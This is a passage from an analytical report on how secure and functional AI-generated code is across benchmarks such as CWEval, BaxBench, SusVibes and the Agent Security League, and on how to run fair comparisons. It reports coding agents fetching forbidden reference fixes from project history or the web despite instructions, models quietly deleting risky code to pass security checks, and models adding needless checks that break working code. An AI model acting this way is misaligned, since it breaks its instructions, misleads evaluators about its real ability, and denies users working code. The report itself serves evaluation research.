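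A correct program may also fail because the test is too narrow. For example, writing a line break into the log as the two visible characters `\n` stops a forged entry just as well as deleting it. But if a functional test uses an ordinary two-line message and requires the line break to be removed, a function that writes `\n` will fail even though it does everything the user asked for.

BaxBench's scores don't show how much each of these reasons contributed, but function fell further for both models when the prompt named the right things to guard against. If the vague reminder had lowered function mainly by making models guard against the wrong things, the more specific prompt should have restored some of it. This suggests that much of the loss came from the defences themselves, either because they were hard to write or because the tests did not allow for them.

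### Puzzles with nothing to attack

The first reason does not apply to tasks with no security risk, because they need no defence. Wang and colleagues, who trained models to look for weaknesses as they reason, also measured how a general security prompt affects scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained problems in the style of programming contests. In the text of the paper, they report that scores fell by 4.1% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 6.2% for o3.

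These figures are in percentage points, and the second appears to be wrong. The full table in the same paper gives scores of 73.1% and 69.0% for o4-mini, matching the stated fall of 4.1 points. For o3, it gives 59.4% and 52.3%, a fall of 7.1 points. In relative terms, o4-mini lost about 6% of its correct solutions and o3 about 12%.

| Model | Plain prompt | General security prompt | Detailed security prompt |
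|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 73.1% | 69.0% | not tested |
| o3 | 59.4% | 52.3% | not tested |
| QwQ 32B | 59.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama 70B-D | 53.8% | 52.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen 32B-D | 53.2% | 54.4% | 52.3% |
| Qwen 14B-D | 52.0% | 46.2% | 48.5% |

Each model wrote only one program per problem. The spacing of the published scores suggests that there were about 340 problems, so o4-mini solved roughly 14 fewer with the security prompt and o3 roughly 24 fewer. The drop for o4-mini could be chance, but the drop for o3 is less likely to be. Results for the four open-weight models were less consistent, and one of them did slightly better with the security prompt.

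Still, five of the six models scored lower, and on these problems it is very unlikely that the reason is that secure solutions are harder. Overly narrow tests are also an unlikely cause, since a contest problem normally says exactly which inputs are allowed, and a program that rejects one of them is wrong. The remaining explanations are that the models added needless checks or that the request for security diverted attention from the problem. The review cycle that Bruni and colleagues tested had a similar effect, lowering GPT-4o mini's HumanEval score by ten points.

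The detailed prompt, which makes the model decide which weaknesses apply, asks for far more security work than the general one. It lowered the open-weight models' scores for working code by about 1 point on average, compared with 2 for the general prompt. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that models add fewer needless safeguards when they first work out which dangers apply.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, QwQ's LiveCodeBench score fell by 6.8 points after security training and by 1.8 points with the general prompt, although they describe training, in contrast to prompting, as a way to gain security while preserving function. When QwQ learned from its own reasoning instead of DeepSeek R1's, it lost only 3.6 points, but its joint score on CWEval also improved less.

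In another variation, they trained QwQ on security reasoning about contest problems, and its joint score on CWEval fell from 48.2% to 45.9%. The problems contained no security concerns, so they think the model was learning from concerns that the teacher had mostly made up.

### When the reminder brings nothing in return

Wang and colleagues also tried the two security prompts on CWEval, whose tasks involve security risks. The table shows the change from the plain prompt in percentage points. The functional changes are calculated from the joint score and the secure share of working programs.

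| Model | General prompt: functional | General prompt: joint | Detailed prompt: functional | Detailed prompt: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | −2.0 | +5.9 | −5.6 | +12.5 |
| Llama 70B-D | +0.2 | +4.9 | −3.4 | +5.9 |
| Qwen 14B-D | −5.2 | +1.5 | −4.3 | +3.3 |
| Qwen 32B-D | −7.2 | −5.1 | −10.4 | +1.2 |

With the detailed prompt, all four models followed the BaxBench pattern, in which fewer programs work but the joint score rises. The general prompt had less predictable effects. With it, Qwen 32B-D wrote fewer working programs, and the share of those that were secure stayed at about 63%, so its joint score fell. This is the clearest case of a request for secure code lowering the joint score.

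Narrow tests are a less likely explanation on CWEval than on BaxBench, because CWEval's functional tests accept at least the secure sample solutions. They could still reject another valid defence chosen by a model.

### Specific advice in a larger benchmark

*SECODEPLT* (2024) reports a more uniformly positive result. The benchmark runs functional and security tests on tasks in Python, C, C++ and Java, and classifies each answer as not working, working but insecure, or working and secure. The "security reminder" raised the share of working, secure answers in every language for all six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper shows these results in bar charts without numbers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

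The reminder in this benchmark gives guidance on a specific weakness. In one task, the model has to write a function that uses a regular expression to separate the text inside a pair of brackets from the text outside. The reminder is to make sure that the pattern cannot lead to "catastrophic backtracking", which makes matching extremely slow. For a function that finds log files, the reminder is to verify that the file is inside the permitted folder. The result agrees with what happened on BaxBench when the prompt named the weaknesses, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a general instruction to "write secure code".

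The exact wording of the guidance mattered little, as the results changed by less than 3% when GPT-4o or Claude rephrased it. The researchers also tried the 153 original Python tasks by hand in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. With the guidance, the agent's code passed 67.4% of the security tests that run the program, up from 52.8%. The agent still often failed to follow explicit security instructions.

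### Rising and falling scores without functional tests

*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a study for the security firm IOActive, compared prompts with six levels of security advice. The first level didn't mention security, later ones added the phrase "Write secure code" or gave examples of secure and insecure code, and the last asked the model to review and fix its own output. Nine models wrote programs for 730 everyday requests in 27 languages. Automated detectors scanned each program and gave it 0, 1 or 2 points. The table shows scores for five models at four of the levels, as percentages of the maximum.

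| Model | No mention of security | "Write secure code" | Code examples | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.9% | 61.7% | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.3% | 59.1% | 59.8% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4 | 56.8% | 55.0% | 59.0% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.1% | 51.1% | 59.0% | 54.2% |
| Code Llama 34B | 60.3% | 53.9% | 56.0% | 53.6% |

The simple phrase raised the scores of the two Claude models and lowered those of the other seven. Flood therefore advises developers to avoid the phrase with most models and to give locally run open-weight models no security prompt.

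That advice goes further than the evidence, because Flood's score, unlike *SECODEPLT*, doesn't check whether the program works. If a model responds to "Write secure code" with a longer and more complete program, the detectors have more code to search for flaws, and the model's score can fall even though its code has become more useful. The ranking of models without any security prompt suggests that this matters. StarCoder2, an open-weight model with 15 billion parameters, scored 62.8%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 59.5%. The original StarCoder also looked safe in early tests, mainly because so few of its programs worked.

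One short phrase raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by nearly 6 points, while temperature alone could move a score by 3.2. But if the phrase also led to fewer working programs, as the reminder did for an older Claude model on BaxBench, part of that gain could come from programs that did less. GPT-4's fall of 1.8 points is too small to support advice either way.

### Four methods tested again

Researchers have also built more elaborate methods to steer a model towards secure code. Most developers of these methods had tested security on one set of tasks and functionality on another. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2026), Dai and colleagues evaluated four well-known methods by testing both on the same programs.

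SVEN and SafeCoder train the model further on pairs of secure and insecure code. CodeGuard+ steers the model's choice of each next word towards secure code without further training, and adds hints to the prompt, such as the name of a safer function. PromSec scans the finished program, has a second AI system repair it, and has the original model turn the repaired code into a new prompt. It repeats these steps with each new prompt until the scanner finds no vulnerabilities.

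Only PromSec works with closed models, because the other three methods need access to a model's weights or to how it picks words. The table gives PromSec's results on the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench. Bearer is one of the study's three scanners, and the joint score requires a clean result from all three. The last column is calculated.

| Model | Passed Bearer's scan | Functional score | Joint score | Conditional vulnerability rate |
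|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5% | 50.8% | 32.2% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with PromSec | 73.3% | 31.7% | 24.5% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 60.4% | 37.7% | 38% |
| GPT-4o with PromSec | 68.6% | 46.2% | 35.6% | 23% |

PromSec lowered both models' joint scores, by a lot for GPT-3.5 Turbo and slightly for GPT-4o, even though the scanner's results alone suggest it made both safer. With PromSec, GPT-4o wrote 138 fewer programs that worked but were insecure, and 24 fewer that worked and were secure. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the drops were 130 and 88, so it lost far more secure working programs for each insecure working program avoided than either closed model did on BaxBench.

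Some open-weight models fared worse, with PromSec cutting the joint scores of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and Qwen2.5-Coder by more than half. CodeGuard+ was a partial exception among the four methods because it raised the joint scores of Code Llama and Mistral. It had some advantage, though, because Dai and colleagues first scanned the programs the model wrote unaided, then chose hints to prevent the flaws they had found.

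Much of the damage was to code that had no detected flaw. Of the 367 programs that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote correctly and securely without PromSec, 115 stopped working with it, although they still passed all three scans. Some might have failed on any second attempt, but a method meant to repair insecure code should not break nearly a third of the programs that were already sound.

Dai and colleagues also examined 183 cases in which DeepSeek-Coder first wrote a working but insecure program and then, with one of the four methods, a secure one that didn't work. In 143 of them, the second program simply left out the risky code. The share ranged from 60% for SafeCoder to 92% for PromSec. In a few other cases, the output was nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated over and over.

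### What the failures can be blamed on

A model that deletes the risky part of a program has avoided the task, which is different from finding it harder, failing a mistaken check or facing an unfair test. Counting the result as a loss caused by security overstates the trade-off between security and working code. Such deletions explain most of the cases that Dai and colleagues sorted by hand, but those cases came from one small open-weight model under methods that change how it works. It would be rash to assume that Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost its 13 points on BaxBench in the same way.

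The LiveCodeBench results are the best evidence of needless work on ordinary prompts, because its tasks needed no defences. The results don't show how much of the loss on security tasks comes from needless work.

The difficulty that security adds is harder to measure. Vero and colleagues found that secure solutions were on average only 5% longer than insecure ones, but length is a poor guide to difficulty. A login check may take three lines, and one mistake in them can lock every user out.

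The effect of narrow tests is the least well understood. Functional tests can reject a lot of code for unclear reasons, as Dai and colleagues' second set of tasks seems to show. They took the tasks from *SECODEPLT*, had a language model write new test inputs, and ran the reference solution to get the expected outputs. GPT-4o passed all the tests on only 8.7% of these tasks, whereas in *SECODEPLT* itself it passed the functional tests on 75% of the code-completion tasks.

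Dai and colleagues attribute the low score to hard tasks. The two studies' tasks and prompts differed, but difficulty alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap. It is more likely that the new tests often required behaviour that the descriptions didn't specify, which would make any program more likely to fail, secure or not. The published BaxBench scores can't be used to determine whether tests penalise secure programs in particular, because they count both a server that wrongly turns users away and one that is stricter than the tests allow as failures.

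## Coding agents in real projects

The gap between working and secure code is much wider when an AI agent edits a whole project than when a model writes a single function. On CWEval's short tasks, about 30% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's working programs were insecure. When Endor Labs tested the same model as an agent on real Python projects, about 79% of its working solutions were insecure. Newer models do better on whole projects, but still far worse than on single functions. Part of the difference comes from how researchers choose the tasks.

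### How an old repair becomes a new task

Much of the evidence on agents comes from SusVibes, the benchmark behind *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* In vibe coding, a user describes what the software should do and barely looks at the code. Zhao and colleagues collected more than 20,000 past security fixes from open-source projects and kept those in Python that had also added or changed tests. They built each task in five steps:

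1. They restored the project to its state just before the fix, when the feature worked but was vulnerable.
2. An AI agent removed the feature's code.
3. A second agent wrote a request for the missing feature. It worked from the vulnerable version, so that the request would not give away the fix.
4. A third agent checked that the request covered every line of the repaired feature. If it didn't, the process went back to step 2 and removed more code.
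5. The researchers ran the tests on three versions of the project. The one without the feature had to fail both the functional and the security tests, the vulnerable one had to fail only the security tests, and the repaired one had to pass everything.

The security tests come from the programmers who made the original fix. Zhao and colleagues checked them by hand and rewrote any that accepted only one particular implementation.

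The agent being tested gets the request and the project with the feature missing. According to Endor Labs, it also gets the functional tests. It can search the files, run code and revise its work, but it never sees the security tests. Its instructions include a general reminder to consider security.

The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions average 175 changed lines, compared with about 10 in CWEval. A secure solution can depend on code far from the part the agent is writing. In one task, the agent must write the function that checks passwords in Django, a toolkit for building websites. When someone tries to log in with a user name that doesn't exist, Django runs a fake password check so the attempt takes as long as one with a real user name. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a function that returned immediately if an account had no usable password. The function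 works, but an attacker can tell from the faster reply that the account exists.

### Most working solutions were insecure

The version of SusVibes presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 has 186 tasks from 100 repositories and covers 79 CWE types. Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses. Each cell gives the functional score, then the joint score.

| Harness | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
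|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | 57.0%, 11.8% | 37.1%, 12.9% | 21.5%, 5.4% | 18.3%, 6.5% |
| OpenHands | 53.2%, 11.8% | 50.5%, 10.8% | 36.0%, 9.1% | 19.9%, 8.1% |
| Claude Code | 41.4%, 5.9% | 34.9%, 6.5% | 40.3%, 8.6% | 12.9%, 3.8% |

Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-Agent had the highest functional score, but 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure. Gemini 3 Pro in the same harness had a slightly higher joint score.

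The December 2025 preprint gave somewhat different figures, based on 200 tasks from 108 projects and covering 77 CWE types. It did not include Gemini 3 Pro. Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-Agent produced working solutions for 61.0% of tasks and solutions that were both working and secure for 10.5%, so about 83% of its working solutions were insecure. The conclusion is the same, but the two sets of scores shouldn't be mixed because they come from different tasks.

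One comparison in the ICML version seems to support a trade-off. On tasks that all four models had solved, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest coder, had the largest share of secure solutions (30.4%), and Claude 4 Sonnet, the strongest, had the smallest (18.3%). Using the same tasks for every model is a good control because it avoids judging stronger models on harder problems. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 24 to 37 tasks in each harness, so the comparison includes very few tasks.

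### Hints about the weakness

Zhao and colleagues then gave Claude 4 Sonnet more help in SWE-Agent. In one variant, the agent picked the likely weaknesses from a list of all the CWE types in the benchmark before coding. In the other, the researchers told it which weakness the task involved. The last column is calculated.

| Security advice | Functional score | Joint score | Conditional vulnerability rate |
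|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Agent picks the weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Researchers name the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 73% |

Both hints raised the joint score a little and lowered the functional score, as security prompts did on BaxBench. The gains were five and six tasks out of 186, which could be chance. According to Endor Labs, the preprint had found no overall gain.

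When the agent picked the weaknesses itself, it listed about seven per task, although most tasks involve only one. It named 67% of the correct types when its solution was secure and 56% when its solution worked but was insecure. Identifying the right weaknesses seems to help, but it was far from enough to make the code secure.

Naming the weaknesses had a much larger effect on BaxBench, probably because a new server is small enough for the agent to know where each defence belongs. In the Django task, an agent could not learn from the words "timing attack" which other part of the login process its function had to match.

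### Answers the agents found or remembered

Endor Labs has run SusVibes on newer models since early 2026 and publishes the results as the Agent Security League. The league uses the original 200 tasks but excludes 21 from scoring because their security tests are too strict. One test requires an error message worded exactly as in the original fix.

Endor Labs sells security tools, so it benefits from alarming results, but its method seems sound. When it repeated four of the preprint's experiments, most scores came within about three points of the originals. The Weather Report also found a wide gap when it reran SusVibes with funding from a different security company.

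A harder problem is that the tasks are based on public fixes. In early runs, agents often looked up the repaired code in the project's history or on the web, although they had been told not to. In the worst case, they did this on 163 of 200 tasks, which raised the joint score from 1.5% to 64%.

Endor Labs blocked much of this, but a review in June 2026 found that agents had got answers in two other ways. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes a project folder that happened to contain an installed, already repaired copy of the same software. Claude Opus 4.8 found the copy and reproduced the missing code character for character. Such leaked files accounted for only 6 of the 182 confirmed cases.

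In 137 of the cases, the model had apparently memorised the fix during training. The agent wrote text that it could hardly have produced by chance, such as long comments from the original fix or the official number of a vulnerability that the task never mentioned.

The review also corrected a scoring error. The software had counted how many tests failed without always checking which ones, so a solution that failed the security test could still count as secure. The table shows how the joint score changed for several pairings.

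| Model and harness | Before the review | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Cursor | 23.5% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 17.3% | 21.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Cursor | 24.7% | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Cursor | 22.9% | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 23.5% | 14.5% |

Opus 4.8 came fourth in Cursor but would otherwise have come first. *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records* (Haynes, 2026) reported that Opus 4.7 was the first model to pass 20%. Under the corrected scores, Opus 4.7 did not pass 20%, but GPT-5.4, tested a month earlier, did.

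The corrected scores are also inexact. Counting a recalled fix as a failure can make them too low, since the model might have solved the task without recalling it. They can also be too high, since a remembered fix may go undetected if the model writes it in its own words.

### The same model in another harness

A League score belongs to a model and a harness together. Plate (2026), in *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex*, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 87.2% on function and 23.5% on the joint score in Cursor, but 61.5% and 20.1% in Codex. (Codex here is OpenAI's current harness, not the 2021 model of the same name.)

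The table gives corrected scores for this model and three others. The last column is calculated.

| Model | Harness | Functional score | Joint score | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 62.6% | 22.4% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | Cursor | 72.6% | 29% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | Claude Code | 59.8% | 19.0% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Cursor | 75.4% | 20.7% | 73% |
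| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 73.7% | 14.5% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Cursor | 27.9% | 5.6% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Code | 44.1% | 9.5% | 78% |

For GPT-5.5, the harness mostly affected whether the code worked. Plate looked at 30 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed in Codex but another pairing of model and harness solved. GPT-5.4 had also failed 16 of them in Codex, which suggests that the harness caused those failures. One of the other failures looks more like the model's mistake. The task involved saving a secret to a file that other users shouldn't be able to read. GPT-5.5 passed an option called `opener` to a function that doesn't accept it, and the program crashed. A similar Python function does accept that option, which can be used to restrict who may read a new file, so GPT-5.5 may have broken the program while trying to make it secure.

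For Fable 5.0, the harness also affected security. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports 25 tasks that the model solved securely only in Cursor. On 13 of them, its code from Claude Code worked but was insecure. The opposite happened on three tasks. Cursor sometimes served a version of the model without reasoning, so the difference may not be due to the harness alone.

One of the 13 tasks shows how a small feature of the harness can affect security. The agent had to write a file store that keeps every request inside one folder. In Claude Code, the model's first draft checked the file names in every function, including the one that lists files. Claude Code rejected the draft because the model hadn't yet read the file it was about to overwrite. The model then rewrote the code and left the check out of the listing function. In Cursor, the final code kept that check.

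### Progress during 2026

In April 2026, Endor Labs concluded that coding agents were getting better at writing working code but not at writing secure code. Later models have overtaken that conclusion. These are the League's results for successive top Anthropic models in Claude Code, with the last column calculated:

| Model | Functional score | Joint score | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
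| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 43% |

(Endor Labs revised Fable 5.0's scores slightly after June.)

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, functional performance improved while the vulnerability rate barely changed, which fits the lag view. After that, security improved faster. Between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5.1, the joint score rose by 29 points and the functional score by 18.5. Claude Code also changed during the year, so the gains may not be due to the models alone.

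Fable 5.2's figures come from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, published in November 2026. ("FuncPass" and "SecPass" are the League's names for the functional and joint scores.) The testers removed 63 of its solutions as recalled fixes, compared with 16 for Fable 5.1. The drop in its functional score is therefore weak evidence about its coding skill. Its lower vulnerability rate is also hard to interpret, because the rate now covers a different selection of tasks.

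OpenAI's models provide a cleaner comparison. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports that, in the same harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 14.5 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on function and 14.0 points higher on the joint score. Reviewers confirmed no recalled fixes for Astra and one prohibited solution for Sol, so recall is unlikely to explain the gain.

Better coding still doesn't guarantee better security. Endor Labs' *Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Code* reports a functional score of 82.6% for Claude Sonnet 5, about the same as Astra's, but a joint score of only 19.6%, compared with Astra's 34.1%.

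### Projects in Java and C

SusVibes and the League cover only Python. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (January 2026) introduced *RealSec-bench*, a set of 105 tasks from 30 Java repositories, covering 19 CWE types. They ran CodeQL on popular projects, picked functions it flagged, and had GPT-4.1 and two security engineers discard false alarms. The models had to write those functions from descriptions that did not mention security.

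Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best functional score, 16.2%, and none of the five models had a joint score above 6% on a single attempt. These scores are much lower than the League's, but the models were older and wrote each function in a single answer, without being able to explore the project or run their code as an agent can. Showing the models related code from the project sometimes helped them write working programs but did little for security. General security guidelines helped some models and harmed others, often because their code no longer compiled.

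The choice of tasks also keeps the joint scores low. Log injection accounts for 56% of RealSec-bench, and it is the weakness that nearly every model fails to prevent on CWEval. A model that never prevented it could score at most 44% on RealSec-bench.

*SecureVibeBench* (2026) tests coding agents on 105 tasks from C and C++ projects. Each task recreates the point at which a human programmer introduced a vulnerability. It reports that the best agent it tested solved 23.8% of the tasks both correctly and securely.

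### Why the gap is wider

The choice of tasks probably explains a large part of the wider gap, and the difficulty of securing code in a big project explains much of the rest. Neglect of security also contributes, but no experiment has separated the three causes.

Every SusVibes task comes from a feature that a human programmer first implemented with a vulnerability. A task enters the benchmark only if that version passes the functional tests and fails the security tests, so the programmers' original versions would score 100% on function and 0% on security. Fable 5.1's joint score of 37.4% is better than that, but it doesn't show that the model is more careful than people, because the benchmark leaves out the features that people implemented securely the first time. For the same reason, the benchmark's vulnerability rates are likely to be well above those for everyday programming.

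A small experiment on ordinary features gave much better results. Ong and Vikati (2026) had Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 in Codex build the same web app, with logins, file uploads and search, and then ran 33 attacks on it. The apps withstood 92% to 96% of the attacks when built with FastAPI, a Python framework, and 73% to 75% when built with Next.js, a JavaScript one. In the League, the same two pairings of model and agent had joint scores of 10.6% and 21.8%. The experiment measured the share of attacks withstood and the League scored whole tasks, but the contrast is consistent with the choice of tasks mattering a great deal.

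Task difficulty also matters. In April, the League's first 13 pairings together produced a working solution for 90.5% of the tasks but a secure one for only 33%. At least some of the other security tests were hard but possible to pass, because by September Fable 5.1 alone had solved more tasks securely than all 13 pairings combined.

One of its solutions shows why they were hard. The task was to make the error log of Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, available over the network. The obvious way is to serve the log as an ordinary file, and this works. According to Compagna, the agent read the code that serves such files and noticed that it skips the login check, so anyone on the network could have read the log. The agent then wrote a version that requires a login. Nothing in the request hinted at this danger, and a test on a single function would not have included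 it.

The agents in SusVibes and the League were told to consider security, so neglect cannot be the whole explanation. They may be influenced more by the surrounding code than by a general reminder. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Vechev (2026) reports that agents wrote vulnerable code more often when the existing project contained similar flaws. The effect was small for new server applications, where insecure neighbouring code lowered the joint score by 3.4% on average. It was much larger in C and C++ tasks where a mistake could corrupt memory. In those tasks, the average gap between secure and insecure surroundings was 35.4%. Asking the agents to be careful about security weakened the effect but did not remove it.

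When asked to explain their choices, the agents recognised the vulnerability they had introduced in 69.9% of cases. This suggests that many of the mistakes did not come from ignorance, although spotting a flaw afterwards is easier than avoiding it while writing code. SusVibes may encourage the same kind of copying, because it restores each project to a time before the fix, when other parts of the code could still contain the same mistake.

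## How to run a fair comparison

A fair comparison changes one thing and holds constant everything else that could affect the result. This is difficult with AI models because companies combine many changes in each release and let users control only some of them. The two studies of successive model versions both used the same 119 CWEval tasks and included GPT-4o, but most of their other settings differed.

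| Setting | Cannavale and colleagues | Santos de Moura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in the newest GPT model | Off | On |
| Programs per task | 10 | 100 |
| Temperature | 0.8 | 0.8, but 1 for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini |
| Version of GPT-4o | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Precision of open-weight models | 16 bits per weight | Mostly 8 bits, 4 bits for Kimi |

### Reasoning and room to finish

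Cannavale and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning so that extra thinking time wouldn't affect the comparison. The setting was also realistic, because developers get no reasoning unless they change the default, which is "none" according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. Santos de Moura and colleagues left reasoning on and treated it as one of the ways companies improve their models.

Models can reasonably be compared with reasoning on or off, but either choice limits the conclusions. For example, the 20.5-point drop in the gap from GPT-4o to GPT-5 does not show how much reasoning contributed. The two studies suggest that most of OpenAI's progress did not depend on reasoning. In one, with reasoning off, the gap on a single attempt fell from about 31 points for GPT-4o to 14 for GPT-5.2. In the other, it fell from about 31 points for GPT-4o to 10 for GPT-5 and then rose to 13 for GPT-5.6 Sol,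 with reasoning on for both newer models. Reasoning may therefore account for a few points, but a direct test would run the same model with reasoning on and off.

Such a test isn't possible with every model. OpenAI let users set o3 to low, medium or high effort, but not to none.

Reasoning also counts toward the token limit. A model that needs 3,000 tokens of reasoning will reach CWEval's original limit of 2,048 before it writes any code. Like a refusal, the empty answer lowers both the functional and the joint score, and it may shrink the gap between them. A low limit could therefore make a reasoning model appear to code poorly but securely.

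Santos de Moura and colleagues raised the token limit to 65,536 for most models and to 32,768 for two Qwen models that could not handle more. The four oldest closed models kept the original limit because they don't reason. Different limits are fair here as long as every model has room to finish. Researchers can check this by counting the answers that hit the limit.

### Temperature

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini accept only a temperature of 1. A user quotes the error message for other values in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Because of this limit, Santos de Moura and colleagues ran these two models at 1 and the others at 0.8. The extra randomness can help when one success in fifty attempts is enough and hurt when only one attempt counts.

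Whether a model accepts a temperature setting can also depend on whether its reasoning is on. According to another forum thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning is off, but reasoning models generally don't. A researcher who compares GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning, and sets the temperature to 0.8 for the run without it, may therefore change both reasoning and temperature. Shaw's test of Claude's extended thinking had this problem. Running both versions at a temperature of 1 would avoid it.

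Some researchers set the temperature to 0 to get repeatable results. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, warn that this doesn't guarantee identical answers, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change a word and then everything after it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. If a model gets some true-or-false questions right 60% of the time and others 40% of the time, then at a temperature of 0 it may always get the first group right and the second group wrong. Its answers no longer vary, but its score depends more on which questions the test includes. It is safer to collect several answers at the normal temperature and average their scores.

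### Which model, exactly

"GPT-4o" refers to several dated versions. Santos de Moura and colleagues list theirs as the May 2024 version, but they reused results from Peng and colleagues, who had run the August version. Cannavale and colleagues ran the November version. The mismatch hardly affects the scores, since the gap on a single attempt was 30.6 points for the August version and works out to 31.3 for the November one. But it does affect the timeline, because OpenAI's improvement between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol took 23 months, not the 26 implied by the listed date.

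A company can also change a service without changing the model's name or date. With some answers, OpenAI returns a "fingerprint", a code that changes when the company alters the system behind the model. Baltes and colleagues recommend recording it, but point out that nobody outside the company can go back to an earlier version of the system. Researchers who compare two prompts should therefore alternate them. If they run one prompt in March and the other in April, an unannounced update in between could look like an effect of the prompt.

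Researchers can't control for some differences between models because companies keep them secret. OpenAI and Google don't disclose the size of their models, so Santos de Moura and colleagues sorted these into flagship and compact models by price, and sorted open-weight models by size. Their finding that compact models are often less secure is useful to a buyer, but for closed models it doesn't show that small size is the reason. Baltes and colleagues recommend including an open-weight model in every study, so that others can repeat at least part of the work on a model that won't change.

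Open-weight models raise a different problem because people often run them in compressed form. The Kimi models ran at 4 bits per weight, and Llama, in the other study, ran at 16. All three Kimi versions had the same compression, so this difference doesn't affect Moonshot's trend over time, but it could distort a comparison of Kimi with Llama. Renting the model from a hosting company doesn't solve the problem. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

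The guide suggests a small trial run to see whether the results roughly match the developer's published scores. That check is too weak for secure coding because developers mostly publish functional scores. A better check would be to run one model on the same tasks at full precision and in compressed form, then compare the joint scores.

### Equal settings or equal cost

In this invented example, model A answers immediately for 1 cent, while model B reasons first and costs 4 cents. With one answer each, A gets a joint score of 50% and B gets 58%. For the same 4 cents, though, A could write a program, review it and revise it, which would raise its score to 61%. B therefore scores higher when both models get one attempt with the same prompt, but not when both get the same budget.

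Both comparisons are fair, but they serve different purposes. Equal settings suit a researcher who wants to know what changed between two versions of a model, while equal cost suits a company that wants as much secure, working code as possible from its budget. The network's guide similarly distinguishes holding prompts and settings constant from finding the conditions under which each model performs best. It says the scoring must be the same for every model in either case.

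Even identical prompts can favour one model. Baltes and colleagues cite research in which the prompt formats that worked well for one model often did not work well for another. Tuning the prompt for each model removes this bias but creates another, because the more settings researchers try, the more likely one of them is to do well by luck. Peng and colleagues ran each model in their main comparison at four temperatures and published the best results. They chose those results using the same 119 tasks that they reported, so the scores are probably slightly too high.

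The remedy is to choose settings on one group of tasks and report results on another. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the tasks for the final test, which would be 24 to 36 tasks on CWEval. All versions of a task in different programming languages would also have to go into the same group. Otherwise, researchers would be choosing settings on tasks that also appear in the final test in another language.

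Equal-cost comparisons should include the whole cost of getting a usable program. Kabanov's threat models and reviews made the code four to five times as expensive, so a fair comparison would spend the same budget on several attempts with the plain prompt and an automatic security test to choose among them.

### How small a change 119 tasks can detect

Santos de Moura and colleagues could not tell Google's 2.7-point narrowing on a single attempt from chance (p = 0.486), but that doesn't mean that nothing changed. How large a change their experiment could have detected follows from the two published numbers:

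1. The standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves a result. A p-value of 0.486 means that the change was 0.70 standard errors. One standard error is therefore 2.7 / 0.70, or about 3.9 points.
2. A change counts as significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, here 7.6 points.
3. If the true change were exactly 7.6 points, chance would push the measured change below the threshold half the time. For an 80% chance of success, the usual target, the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger.
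4. The smallest change that the experiment could reliably detect is (1.96 + 0.84) × 3.9, or about 11 points.

So the published result is consistent with Google's gap narrowing by 10 points or widening by 5. The same steps give very different answers for other comparisons at k = 1. The last two columns are approximate because they come from rounded figures.

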